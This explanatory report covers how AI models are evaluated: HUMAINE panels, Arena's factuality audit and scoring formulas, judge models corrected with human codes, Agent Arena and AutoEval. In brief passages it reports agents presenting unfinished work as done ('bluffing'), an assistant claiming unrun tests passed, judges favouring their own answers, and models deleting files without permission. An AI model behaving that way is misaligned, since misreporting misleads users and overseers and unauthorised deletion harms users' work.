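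HUMAINE is cheap compared with expert grading. Participants earned £9 an hour and usually took about 15 minutes per conversation, or £2.25 each. Pay for the whole set of 119,890 answers therefore came to roughly £54,000, without recruitment fees or the cost of running the models. For that money, it gets known voters, longer conversations and separate answers about separate qualities. The main weakness it shares with an open arena is that voters cannot easily check facts. Paid participants may also invent a topic to complete the task, whereas many arena visitors want an answer.

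The panel doesn't fully represent the public either. People aged 55 and over who do paid online studies are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age, and census weights cannot correct for that. The researchers also did not recruit by education or income.

### Whose judgement should count

Who should judge depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Only someone who reads both languages can tell whether a translation is faithful. Freitag and colleagues' study included a human translation that was deliberately paraphrased freely. WMT's raters ranked it last, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because those are easier to rate. Collecting more ratings from such workers would have made the mistaken ranking look more certain without correcting it.

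Experts have no special authority on matters of taste. A novelist may find a bedtime story predictable while the tired parent who asked for it finds it ideal. If professionals disagree about taste, further training would mostly teach them to share one person's preferences.

Experts can also be poor judges of what is useful to people who know less than they do. A pharmacist should check the dose in a leaflet on how to take a new medicine, but may not notice a missing step because they fill it in automatically. Patients would notice the gap or get the instructions wrong. Asking patients when they would take the next tablet would be a better test than asking whether they liked the leaflet, since people can feel they have understood something when they haven't. GDPval has a version of this problem, because its tasks include customer support conversations and its graders are people who do that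 work, not the customers who would read the replies.

These cases suggest splitting the judgement between different people. HUMAINE separates the qualities but asks the same participants about all of them, including trust. MQM separates accuracy from fluency but has the translator judge both. An organiser could instead ask professionals to code the errors, then ask intended users which of the acceptable answers they prefer. This would cost less than having professionals judge everything, and it would prevent an attractive answer with a dangerous mistake from winning.

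Census weights treat every adult in the country as equally relevant, which is a sensible default for a general ranking but wrong for a company whose customers are mostly pensioners. Separate rankings for each group are more useful to such a company, but they require far more data. HUMAINE has since grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), but the paper's analysis had to leave out 18 of the models to have enough connected comparisons within each group. One ethnic group contributed 14,266 of the remaining votes and another only 1,392, so an unweighted average would have mostly reflected the larger group.

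The same paper discusses maximal lotteries, a voting rule that can return a mixture of models instead of one winner. The rule sets each model's probability so that no rival would beat a random draw from the mixture more than half the time. This avoids declaring one model the best when large groups disagree. The rule suits a service that can send different requests to different models. A person choosing one assistant to subscribe to would probably learn more from the ranking by people of a similar age.

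## Auditing a sample of arena battles

An organiser can have answers checked for errors and still keep the open vote. On 14 July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that tries to combine the two. Visitors vote as before, but Arena also fact-checks both answers in a random sample of their battles and fits each model's score to the votes and the fact-checks together. Software does the checking, and Arena adjusts it using a set of claims whose truth has already been established.

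*How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (Arena, 2026) explains that the factuality ranking covers text and search, but readers have to switch it on. Arena built it because checking facts by hand is slow, so errors may not show up in the votes. Style control addresses the same problem indirectly, by discounting features that might distract voters from errors, while the audit looks for the errors themselves.

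### From two answers to a soft win

The software first splits each answer into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to be true or false on their own. It then keeps only the claims that someone could check on the web. For example, it keeps a statement of the US president's age, even if it is wrong, but drops opinions of the president's work and details from invented stories.

Search agents, language models that can search the web, then estimate the probability that each claim is true. In February, Arena (2026) had tested a similar tool that let users ask several models to check the claims in a chat. For the ranking, Arena also calibrates the estimates. If the agents give a group of claims a probability of 0.9 but only 80% of such claims in the annotated set are true, calibration lowers the estimate to 0.8.

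Suppose a visitor asks for advice on seeing the Eiffel Tower, and the two answers contain these claims (the probabilities are invented):

| Answer | Claim | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | Built for the 1889 World's Fair | 0.99 |
| A | 330 metres tall | 0.95 |
| A | Repainted about every seven years | 0.90 |
| A | Closed on Mondays | 0.04 |
| B | Opened in 1889 | 0.98 |
| B | Open every day of the week | 0.94 |

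The averages are 0.72 for A and 0.96 for B. Arena turns the gap between them into a result between 0 and 1:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B) / T))

Here t_A and t_B are the two averages, and T is a constant that determines how much a gap between them counts. If T is 0.1, A gets 0.08 and B gets 0.92. Arena calls the factuality result soft because a vote would have given one of them 1 and the other 0, or 0.5 each for a tie.

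A modest gap in accuracy can count almost as much as a lost vote, because Arena chooses T so that the factuality results vary as much as the votes do. *Who Defines "Best"?* analysed the 2025 release of Arena votes, in which 27.5% were ties, including votes for "both bad". Those votes have a standard deviation of about 0.43, and results between 0 and 1 can vary that much only if most of them are close to 0 or 1.

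Answer A made four claims, three of them true, and answer B made two, both true. B wins easily because the method compares averages. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on making long answers more accurate, measures accuracy and helpfulness separately. Accuracy is the share of claims that are supported, and helpfulness is the number of supported claims divided by a target number. With a target of four, A would score 75% on both, while B would score 100% for accuracy and 50% for helpfulness. Arena relies on its voters to judge helpfulness.

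The average also treats all mistakes alike. A mistake about the paint would hardly matter, but it would lower A's average by about as much as the mistake about Mondays, which could make the visitor rearrange a trip. Unlike the EBU's audit and the MQM scheme, Arena's method doesn't separate serious errors from lesser ones.

### Answers that make no claims

Many answers contain nothing to check. A poem may make no factual claims, and a cautious model may decline to answer. Arena handles these cases as follows:

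| Checkable claims in the battle | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both answers make them | Soft win, from the formula |
| One answer does, and they are true in aggregate | Tie |
| One answer does, and they are false in aggregate | Loss for the answer that made them |
| Neither answer does | None, but the vote still counts |

A model that never made a checkable claim could therefore never lose a factuality battle, because it would tie with truthful opponents and beat untruthful ones. Arena accepts this because it wants the factuality results to capture the harm of confident false statements, and it relies on voters to vote against evasive answers.

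The rules are less strict about false claims than Arena suggests. If "in aggregate" means that the average probability is above one half, an answer with six true claims and four false ones would tie with a refusal but lose heavily to an answer with a single true claim. So the penalty for a false claim depends a good deal on whether the other answer makes any claims.

### Fitting one score

Arena's composite Bradley–Terry model looks for one set of scores that explains both kinds of result. It does this by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse:

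L = (1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts + a small penalty

The weight w is the share given to factuality, and 25% is the default. The small penalty, known as a ridge penalty, discourages extreme scores. Each of the other two losses has the standard Bradley–Terry form. For one battle it is:

−[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

p is the chance of winning that the scores give to model A. In L_votes, y is the vote: 1 if A won, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a tie. In L_facts, y is the factuality result.

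With only two models, the calculation is simple. Suppose A wins 55% of the votes against B, but its average factuality result is 0.40. (This does not mean that 40% of its claims are true. They are simply less accurate than B's on average.) If both losses are averages over their own battles and the small penalty is negligible, the best-fitting p is the weighted average of the two results:

p = (1 − w) × 0.55 + w × 0.40

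| Weight on factuality | Fitted chance that A wins | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 35 |
| 0.25 | 51.25% | 9 |
| 1/3 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | −17 |
| 1 | 40% | −70 |

The losses must be averages for a weight of 25% to have much effect. If they were totals, millions of votes would far outweigh the audited battles.

At the default weight, one percentage point of votes above 50% offsets three percentage points of factuality below 50%. A model with 55% of the vote stays ahead of its opponent unless its average factuality result falls below 0.35. With 60% of the vote, the threshold is 0.20. An unfactual model could come first if it were popular enough, although Arena maintains that such models will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard".

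The leaders are close together in practice, so Arena is probably right. A 15-point lead, like that of first place over third in the recent text ranking, corresponds to about 52% of the vote. A factuality result just below 0.44 would cancel it. The 25% weight on factuality therefore affects the top of the ranking far more than it appears to, and more than it would if one model were well ahead.

Evasive models gain little by comparison. If a model averaged 0.55 on factuality by avoiding claims, that score would make up for a vote share no lower than about 48.3%. People seldom vote for answers that don't help them, so Arena's reliance on voters seems justified at this weight.

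The factuality results also add uncertainty, because Arena has audited far fewer battles than it has votes. If it had spread 130,000 audited battles evenly across 400 models, each model would appear in about 650, and a score based on factuality alone would have a margin of error of roughly 23 points. A model with a five-point margin on its vote-based score would then have a margin of about seven points in the combined ranking. Margins may well be smaller for newer and more popular models, and larger for little-used ones.

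### What Arena found

Arena's software labelled more than two million claims from real conversations, including over 1.3 million from about 130,000 text battles and over 700,000 from about 40,000 search battles. Answers averaged five claims in text and nearly ten in search. At least one answer made a checkable claim in 76% of text battles and 88% of search battles.

The software classified 87% of the claims in text battles and 89% of those in search battles as true. Even at these rates, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would lower that share. Search answers had a slightly higher rate of true claims but contained almost twice as many claims, so they could easily contain more errors.

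Claims about mathematics were mostly accurate, and those about software, medicine and science were reasonably accurate. Claims about law and government were the least accurate. Arena describes the differences between fields as slight. Visitors may also ask harder questions in some fields than in others.

Models' vote-based scores had only a weak positive correlation with their factuality scores. This fits the criticism that voters miss errors or care more about other things. But the correlation is across models rather than individual votes, and random error in the factuality scores would also weaken it. A more direct test would be to count how often visitors chose the more accurate answer in audited battles where the difference in accuracy was clear.

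The companies' models moved in different directions as the weight on factuality rose:

| Company | Change with more weight on factuality |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rose or stayed level |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | Rose or stayed level |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Fell or stayed level |
| Google (Gemini) | Fell or stayed level |
| Meta (Muse Spark 1.1) | Fell sharply |
| Baidu (Ernie 5.1) | Fell sharply |

Most open-source models also fell, though Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hunyuan Hy3 did not.

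A model can fall in rank when it is judged on accuracy instead of votes, even if it is no less accurate than other models. When two measures have little correlation, the leaders on one are usually closer to average on the other, so most of the voters' favourites would drop anyway. Arena compared models directly, which is more useful, and found that people generally preferred Anthropic's models but that OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual.

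Newer models were not always more accurate. The Gemini 2.5 series was still the most factual of Google's models, and Grok became much less factual with version 4.1 before improving again. Among the leading companies, only OpenAI had improved steadily on both votes and factuality. These findings cover models available in July. Arena has since added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to the text ranking, so the pattern may have changed.

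### The missing details about the annotated claims

The probabilities are only as good as the annotations Arena used to calibrate them. Arena calls these "a high-quality dataset of verified factuality annotations". It doesn't say who made the annotations, whether the annotators were people, how many claims they covered or how often they agreed. Without these details, outsiders can't judge how reliable or valid the 87% and 89% are, or whether the software is equally accurate for every company's models.

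Other researchers have published such details for similar work. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a paper about AI agents that write research reports, states that two professional annotators independently checked the agents' actions and claims in 20 research sessions. Their judgments of about 8,800 items agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.83), and they settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. The paper also gives their qualifications and the time they took, 10 to 20 seconds per item. At that speed, one person would need between 5,600 and 11,000 hours to check Arena's two million claims. Using software for the full audit is therefore reasonable, but Arena could still describe a much smaller annotated set.

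Both the annotators' agreement and their expertise would matter. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. Some of the claims were hidden tests whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Working alone, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of these correctly. Four-fifths of the test claims contained planted errors, so the specialists must have misjudged at least about a quarter of those errors.

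The specialists did much better when they reviewed disputes. AI agents checked the same claims, and when an agent disagreed with the existing label, it had to submit its evidence. A specialist then decided whether that evidence was stronger than the reasons for the original label. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, the labels on the hidden claims were 90.9% correct.

Claims in research reports are harder to check than most claims in a chat, so the 60.8% is a poor guide to the quality of Arena's annotations. But the experiment supports Arena's view that models are becoming better than people at checking facts, at least when the people work alone. It also suggests that an annotated set can be improved by having people review the claims where the software's verdict differs from the first label.

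Arena's help page shows how easily mistakes can get into reference material. It gives "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall" as an example of incorrect information, but that height has been correct since 2022, when the tower gained a new antenna.

Checking each claim with several models helps, but good annotations are still necessary. The fact-checking company Lenz gave 997 claims to five models. The models' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, high enough for tentative conclusions by the usual thresholds. However, on 63% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the majority or there was no majority. Yet the models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 in 76% of their answers. This is a good reason to calibrate the probabilities instead of relying on the models' stated confidence.

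Calibration can correct the agents if they are too confident overall, but it can't identify which claims they got wrong. It may also work well on average but badly for particular topics or models, for example if the annotated set includes few legal claims.

It would also help to know which models do the checking, since Arena doesn't name the models behind its search agents. In September, Arena reported that language models acting as judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. The audit may not have this problem, because checking a claim against web sources leaves less room for favouritism than choosing a preferred answer. But a model and a checker from the same company could share a mistaken belief, so readers who see one company's models rise may reasonably wonder whether that company's models also did the checking.

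### What the web can settle

Arena defines factuality as agreement with verifiable information from credible sources on the internet. This excludes some serious falsehoods. Arena gives the example of an assistant that says all its tests passed when it hasn't run any. This hallucination falls outside the factuality score, since no website could confirm or refute the claim.

Claims about obscure subjects are also difficult to check. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory, moving step by step from well-known subjects to more obscure ones. An audit checked 20,092 of its claims against Wikipedia and other web sources. The share confirmed fell from 94% near the start to 56% among the most remote subjects, while the share found false stayed below 2%. The audit found too little evidence to judge the rest.

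The paper concludes that the model wasn't making more false claims about obscure subjects. This conclusion is too generous, because a claim that nobody can check may still be false. But the result does show how much the treatment of unverifiable claims matters. Arena tries to leave them out. If one gets through and receives a middling probability for lack of evidence, it lowers the answer's average. A model that shares accurate but little-known information could then lose to one that sticks to famous facts.

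The software can also make errors when it extracts claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, warn that inaccurate or incomplete claims undermine the fact-checking that follows. For example, if the software shortens "the museum is free on Sundays for children" to "the museum is free on Sundays", the search agents will correctly mark the claim as false, although the original answer was right.

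An answer can also improve its average by adding easy claims. With one false claim, an answer averages about 50% if it makes two claims and 90% if it makes ten. Voters might find the additional facts tedious, but if they reward the longer answer, padding would raise both parts of the combined score.

Arena describes its fact-checking as "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason not to set its weight to 100%. At that weight, a helpful answer with many claims, 90% of them true, could lose to a very short one without any errors. A weight of 25% reduces the effect of pedantry but does not remove it. If the agents mark a rounded figure as false, the model still loses credit for something that few readers would consider a mistake. A person could estimate how often this happens by coding a small sample of the rejected claims as serious, minor or trivial.

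### One score or several

The choice of 25% is a value judgement, and no experiment could show that it is the correct balance. Arena wanted a weight that would keep factually unreliable models from the top while respecting what people like. Someone checking the rules on inheritance tax would probably want more weight on facts than someone writing a wedding toast. In July, readers could not change the weight on the ranking itself, although the method allows it and Arena had published charts showing how scores vary with the weight.

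A combined score can also hide important differences. Suppose A and C each compete against B:

| Model | Share of votes against B | Average factuality result against B | Combined lead over B at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0.40 | 9 points |
| C | 50% | 0.55 | 9 points |

A and C tie in the combined ranking, though A is more popular and C is more accurate. If A's next version gained ten points, readers could not tell from the combined score whether it had become more accurate or just more popular.

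*Who Defines "Best"?* argues for letting readers set their own priorities. The researchers built a tool that lets people give more weight to the kinds of prompt they care about and see how the Arena ranking changes. They cite Dynaboard, an earlier system that let users weight accuracy, robustness and efficiency. Ten people tried the tool, and the researchers report that it helped them look beyond the overall ranking. A study of ten people is too small to show that people would choose better models this way, but it does show that the approach is practical.

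In over 1,000 of the Arena battles that the same research analysed, the visitor had typed only a greeting. Visitors picked a winner in 79% of them, even though the answers often hardly differed. Fact-checking can't fix this weakness, because such battles usually contain no claims. Battles without claims are left out of the factuality part of the score, but their votes still count in the other part.

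Arenas can also keep qualities separate from the start. *LitReview Arena* (2026) describes a site where annotators compare AI-written literature reviews. They judge five qualities separately, and each quality has its own Bradley–Terry ranking. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) looks for explanations of battle results in "nuggets", individual pieces of information in the answers.

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) appears alongside separate agent rankings for alignment, task outcome, steering and tool use. Separate rankings make a faulty measure easier to notice and correct. In September, for example, Arena changed its steerability score, which had measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got things right the first time received no credit.

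The best argument for a combined score is that each part limits abuse of the other. A ranking based only on factuality would reward models that avoid making claims, and one based only on votes can reward models that make things up convincingly. With two separate rankings, companies could also advertise whichever placed their model higher. Many readers also want a single list and will probably keep using one whatever else Arena publishes.

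It would still be better for Arena to publish separate scores and offer the combined ranking as an option, with a weight that readers can change. Each model's factuality score should appear next to the share of its claims that were true and the share of its answers that made any checkable claims. The share of true claims would preserve the absolute accuracy rate, which is lost when Arena turns the fact-checks into wins and losses. Readers could use the other share to see whether a model's accuracy came from better knowledge or from making fewer checkable claims.

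## Extending human codes with automated judges

The fact-checking software that Arena uses follows a pattern that is now common in audits. People code a small sample of answers, the auditors compare a judge model's codes with the human codes, and the judge then codes everything else. Almost all the data behind the published rates come from the judge, so readers need to know how closely its codes matched the human ones. Arena didn't report this, but a recent audit of mental health advice did.

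### A judge for 35,055 answers

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) examined which treatments language models recommend for mental health problems, and whether the advice depends on who asks. The study used 19 cases, from major depression to a recent bereavement, each written as a clinician, a relative and the person concerned might describe it. Each version came with five questions, one open and four about medication, therapy, procedures and apps. Putting each of the resulting 285 prompts to 41 models three times produced 35,055 answers.

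The answers named treatments and other resources 494,328 times. Even at ten seconds each, one person would have needed almost 1,400 hours to code them. Instead, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, listed each treatment and coded whether the answer recommended it, mentioned it neutrally, advised against it or gave mixed advice. Luna also recorded whether the answer told the user to consult a professional and whether it included a disclaimer, such as saying that the model was not a doctor. The team had compared four candidate judges on accuracy and cost, then refined Luna's instructions and tested them in three rounds on 19 answers before freezing them.

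Eight members of the team then coded answers. In each of two practice rounds, three people coded ten difficult answers. The team had decided in advance to continue if Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was at least 0.80, and to revise the instructions first if it was between 0.67 and 0.80. Next, pairs of coders worked on 100 answers, which the team used to study errors and improve the coding guide.

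The test used another 200 answers. The team compared the judge with the coders on these only once, so it couldn't adjust the rules to fit those answers.

| Code | Alpha between two people | Alpha between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Advised against, or not | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| All four stances | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Includes a disclaimer | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Tells the user to consult a professional | 0.39 | 0.44 |

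On the two-way code, the judge was about as good as a second person, and both figures count as reliable by Krippendorff's thresholds. Flathers and colleagues used this code as their main measure because a user who asks for options may take any mention as a recommendation.

The four-way code is weaker. The coders agreed with the judge slightly more than they agreed with each other, which can happen if the judge's reading falls between theirs, but this doesn't make the judge right. The alpha among the coders was 0.61, which is too low even for tentative conclusions. The finding that models advised against 8.8% of the treatments they named is fairly safe, but the figures of 4.3% for neutral mentions and 1.6% for mixed ones are much less certain.

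The check also favored the judge in one respect. The treatments it had found were already highlighted, and coders could confirm each one with two clicks, but they had to search for any it had missed and copy them into a box. Coders reported 64 omissions, which implies that the judge found 98% of the treatments, but the team acknowledges that this figure is probably too high.

A reliable code can still give the wrong impression. The judge coded 95% of models' answers about procedures for obsessive-compulsive disorder as recommending deep brain stimulation, which involves implanting electrodes in the brain, but the codebook counts conditional advice as a recommendation. The researchers searched the text around each mention of the operation in answers to this question and the open one. Of the 408 answers that mentioned it, 382 reserved it for cases where other treatments had failed. This kind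 of search is a useful supplement to the judge's codes.

Other audits check their judges less thoroughly. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and kept refusing to seek outside help. One researcher coded 100 replies, and the team reported only the codes on which the researcher and the judge, Grok 4.3, had a kappa above 0.60. Because only one person coded the replies, we don't know how well two people would have agreed. Dropping the weak codes was sensible, but some of the remaining codes may have passed by luck, which makes agreement on them look a little better than it is.

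The main result is probably still sound. It came from a separate judge, which recorded whether each reply still recommended outside help. The chatbots kept recommending it through an average of 0.01 refusals at one extreme and 9.94 at the other, out of a maximum of ten. Occasional coding errors could not produce a gap that wide between chatbots.

### Good agreement and a biased rate

An automated judge can agree with people more often than two people agree with each other and still apply a code more often than people do. In the mental health audit, the judge applied the code for consulting a professional to 85% of the test answers, while people applied it to 74%. The judge agreed with people on 82% of the answers, compared with 77% for two people, so a team that looked only at agreement might conclude that the judge could replace a coder.

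Alpha measures how much two coders disagree, regardless of direction, but in a rate, errors in opposite directions cancel out. A judge that wrongly flags 10 answers and misses 10 others still gets the rate right, while one that wrongly flags 20 and misses none overestimates it, though both make 20 errors.

Flathers and colleagues report that 85% of all the answers advised the user to consult a professional. The automated judge produced this figure, and human coders would probably have found a lower one. The comparison between users is more reliable. The judge found this advice in 95% of answers to relatives and patients but only 66% of answers to clinicians, and it would have had to make very different errors for the two groups to create that 29-point gap.

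### Correcting the judge's average

Auditors can use the human codes to correct a biased rate as well as to detect the bias. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applies a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference to the evaluation of AI models. As *AutoEval Done Right* explains it, a small set of human-labelled data corrects the biases in a much larger set of AI-generated labels. In its simplest form, for a rate:

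corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose a judge checks 100,000 answers for a fault and flags 30% of them. People code 500 of these answers, chosen at random, with these results:

| | Judge flags | Judge doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flag | 130 | 40 | 170 |
| People don't flag | 10 | 320 | 330 |
| Total | 140 | 360 | 500 |

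People flagged 34% of the sample and the judge flagged 28%, so the judge's rate was six percentage points too low. Adding six points to the judge's overall rate gives a corrected rate of 36%.

The result differs from the human coders' 34% because the judge flagged a smaller share of answers in the sample than in the full set. The sample probably contained slightly fewer faulty answers than usual by chance, which could not have been detected from the human codes alone.

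The correction also makes the estimate more precise. People alone flagged 8% of the sample and the judge alone flagged 2%, so the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √((0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06²) / 500) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

Answers that people and the judge code the same way add nothing to the first two terms. The judge's rate has a sampling error too, but with 100,000 answers it is too small to matter. The 500 human codes alone would give 34% with a margin of 4.2 points. Reducing that margin to 2.7 points without a judge would take about 1,150 human codes, so using the judge cuts the human coding needed by more than half.

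A poor judge can make things worse. If people alone flagged 20% of the sample and the judge alone flagged 14%, the corrected rate would still be 36%, but the margin would be 5.1 points. The auditors would have done better to ignore the judge. They can avoid this by giving the judge's information a weight, λ:

corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

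When λ is 1, this formula is the same as the first, and when λ is 0 it uses only the human codes. The best weight for the good judge is about 0.8, which reduces the margin slightly, to 2.6 points. For the poor judge it is about 0.2, and the margin is 4.1 points, hardly better than using no judge.

### Which answers people should code

The correction works only if the human-coded answers are a random sample of the ones the judge has coded. Auditors may be tempted to choose clear examples, or to code whatever arrives first. If the judge does well on short answers and badly on long ones, a sample with too many short answers will make it look more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small.

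Auditors can randomly sample some kinds of answer at higher rates than others, provided they know each answer's chance of selection and adjust for it. Suppose they take 250 answers that the judge flagged and 250 that it didn't. People confirm 232 of the flags (93%) and find the fault in 28 of the other answers (11%). A simple count would put the fault rate at 52%, which is too high because flagged answers make up half the sample but only 30% of the full set. The adjusted rate is 0.30 × 93% + 0.70 × 11%, or about 36%.

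Flathers and colleagues used this kind of sample, deliberately including more answers in which the judge had found mixed or negative advice, which gave the coders enough examples of both. Subtracting 11 points from the published 85% would therefore give only a rough correction.

A correction for the whole audit also isn't enough to compare models, because the judge may be more lenient towards some than others. Dividing 500 codes among 41 models would leave only about 12 for each, which would give a margin of about 18 points in the example with the good judge. Auditors who want to rank the models need many more human codes, or at least evidence that the judge makes similar errors for every model.

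The method also can't correct the human coders, because it estimates the rate they would have found if they had coded everything, including any mistakes they share. If two coders disagree as often as those in the mental health audit did about consulting a professional, the corrected rate may depend heavily on whose codes the auditors use, and the margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty.

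### Agent Arena

While auditors have been adopting judge models, Arena has been moving towards coding. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on how well they work as agents with tools such as web search. People use it for real work, and in one week they gave it 160,480 tasks, most often writing code. They see one agent at a time, so there are no pairs and no votes between them. Arena instead derived five signals from each session:

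| Signal | What counted as a good result in June |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on a task was "approve", not "disapprove" |
| Praise or complaint | Explicit praise outnumbered explicit complaints |
| Steerability | The user corrected the agent and accepted its fix |
| Bash recovery | The agent recovered quickly after causing an error with a typed command |
| Tool hallucination | The agent didn't try to use a tool that doesn't exist |

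These signals resemble the categories in a codebook, though people supply some of the evidence through their clicks and messages. In ordinary usage data, people may save their hardest tasks for the model they consider best, which makes it look worse than it is. The site prevents this by choosing the model for each session at random.

For each signal, Arena calculates a model's effect as follows:

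effect = average result with this model − average result if every model were equally common

A model's effect, like its Arena score, depends on the other models in the comparison. Suppose three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks. The average is 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. Adding a fourth model that succeeds in 20% of tasks lowers the average to 50% and raises the first three models' effects to +20, +10 and 0, although none of them has improved.

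Arena averaged the effects on the five signals into a "net improvement" for each model. In the 13 August ranking of 49 models, based on about 1.8 million sessions, Claude Opus 5 had a net improvement of 12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol had 10.86% (Arena, 2026).

A revision on 18 November replaced these percentages with index scores. Four days later, Arena listed 69 models in its coding ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 more than the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, however, Fable was second with 1,338 points, eight fewer than Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its overall lead must therefore come mainly from the other signals, which cover praise, steerability and handling typed commands. Fable's median cost per task was $33.11, compared with $8.38 for Sonnet, which may matter to a buyer who mostly wants finished tasks.

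Random assignment doesn't ensure the codes are right, however. Software can easily count clicks and calls to nonexistent tools, but deciding whether a message is a complaint, whether a user has accepted a fix or whether an error was the model's fault takes interpretation. Arena's launch article defines the signals but reports no comparison with human coders, so the accuracy of these codes is unknown.

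Even users' clicks can be misleading evidence. Some users won't click, and dissatisfied ones may leave instead. If one model drives users away more often than another, its approval rate will be too high, even though the site assigned both models at random. Users may also approve unfinished work. Arena found that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believed the agent might praise it, and the praise would count in its favour.

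### Predicting the votes

Arena has also automated its traditional rankings. On 30 July, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval scores, which give a new model a provisional place before people have cast enough votes. The scores come from a reward model, which Arena trained on millions of past votes to estimate how much people would like each answer.

To rate a new model, Arena has it answer prompts from recent battles. The reward model scores each new answer and an existing answer to the same prompt. A formula like the one for the factuality ranking's soft wins then turns the difference between the two scores into a partial win. In the formula's basic form, scores of 2.0 and 1.5 would give the first answer about 0.62 of a win. Arena combines these artificial votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates the new model's score in the usual way. The process takes less than an hour.

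These scores come with a published comparison with human votes, unlike the signals in Agent Arena. Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate models released later. The resulting ranking correlated at more than 0.98 with the one from live votes. For pairs of models more than ten points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time, and for gaps of more than 15 points it always did. The test is fair because the reward model had never seen votes on the new models.

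The high correlation is less informative than the results for pairs, because a ranking that includes both excellent and mediocre models is fairly easy to get roughly right. In the recent text ranking described earlier, the first model was four points ahead of the second and 15 ahead of the third. AutoEval would probably put the first above the third, but it couldn't determine which model was best. The live votes hadn't clearly determined that either.

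The comparison also shows only that the reward model predicts votes. If visitors prefer long answers or overlook false claims, a reward model that predicts their votes perfectly will rate answers the same way. AutoEval therefore automates arena voting but does not audit the answers. It will also need regular retraining, because voters' standards change and new models may have strengths the old votes did not cover.

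Arena labels AutoEval scores and updates them once people have voted. It could also use the first few hundred votes for a correction like the one in *AutoEval Done Right*, which describes a different method despite the similar name. Suppose the reward model gives a new model 58% of 10,000 artificial votes. In 500 battles on which people have also voted, the reward model gives it 57% and people give it 53%. Subtracting that difference from 58% gives a corrected figure of 54%, which reduces the new model's lead over an average opponent from about 56 rating points to 28. The correction requires the 500 battles to have the same mix of prompts and opponents as the other 10,000. Arena could meet this condition more easily than most auditors because it pairs models at random.

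### Judges that prefer their own answers

Arena reports that the text version of AutoEval's reward model predicted people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models did. The reward model also has an advantage over chatbot judges because it isn't one of the competitors. In a study that Arena published in September, chatbots acting as judges showed the bias mentioned earlier, preferring their own answers 70% more often than people did. If people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, that model as judge would choose them 68% of the time. On Arena's scale, this difference is about 200 points.

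The comparison with people doesn't prove that the judges are wrong. A strong model may favour its own answers because they are better, and voters can miss the difference. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on tasks with known answers in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* They found that much of the judges' preference for their own answers was justified, but that judges still tended to favour their own answers when these were wrong.

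Some of that remaining preference may be incompetence, because a model that can't solve a problem will often fail to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge wrongly chooses its own answer with how often it wrongly chooses another model's incorrect answer. If the rates are 30% and 29%, for example, the judge is bad at the task but hardly biased towards itself. Only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant after this comparison was applied to 37,448 queries. So the bias is real in many cases, but studies without such a baseline exaggerate how common it is.

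The right baseline depends on the judge's purpose. Arena's comparison with people is appropriate for a judge that stands in for arena voters, since it should match their choices. A judge that checks facts should match the facts, even if most voters would have chosen the other response.

Coding, like fact-checking, leaves a judge less room for favouritism but doesn't remove the risk. GPT-5.6 Luna coded its own answers in the mental health audit, and Grok 4.3 coded replies from Grok 4.7 in the suicide audit. To detect favouritism, auditors could compare the judge's errors on its own company's models with its errors on other models, but 200 test answers spread across 41 models are too few for that. It would be easier to have another company's model code the same answers and see whether the ranking changes.

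### Rare misbehaviour and tough calls

Judge errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. On 8 October, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which compares how well 27 models did what the user wanted without overstepping in 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't.

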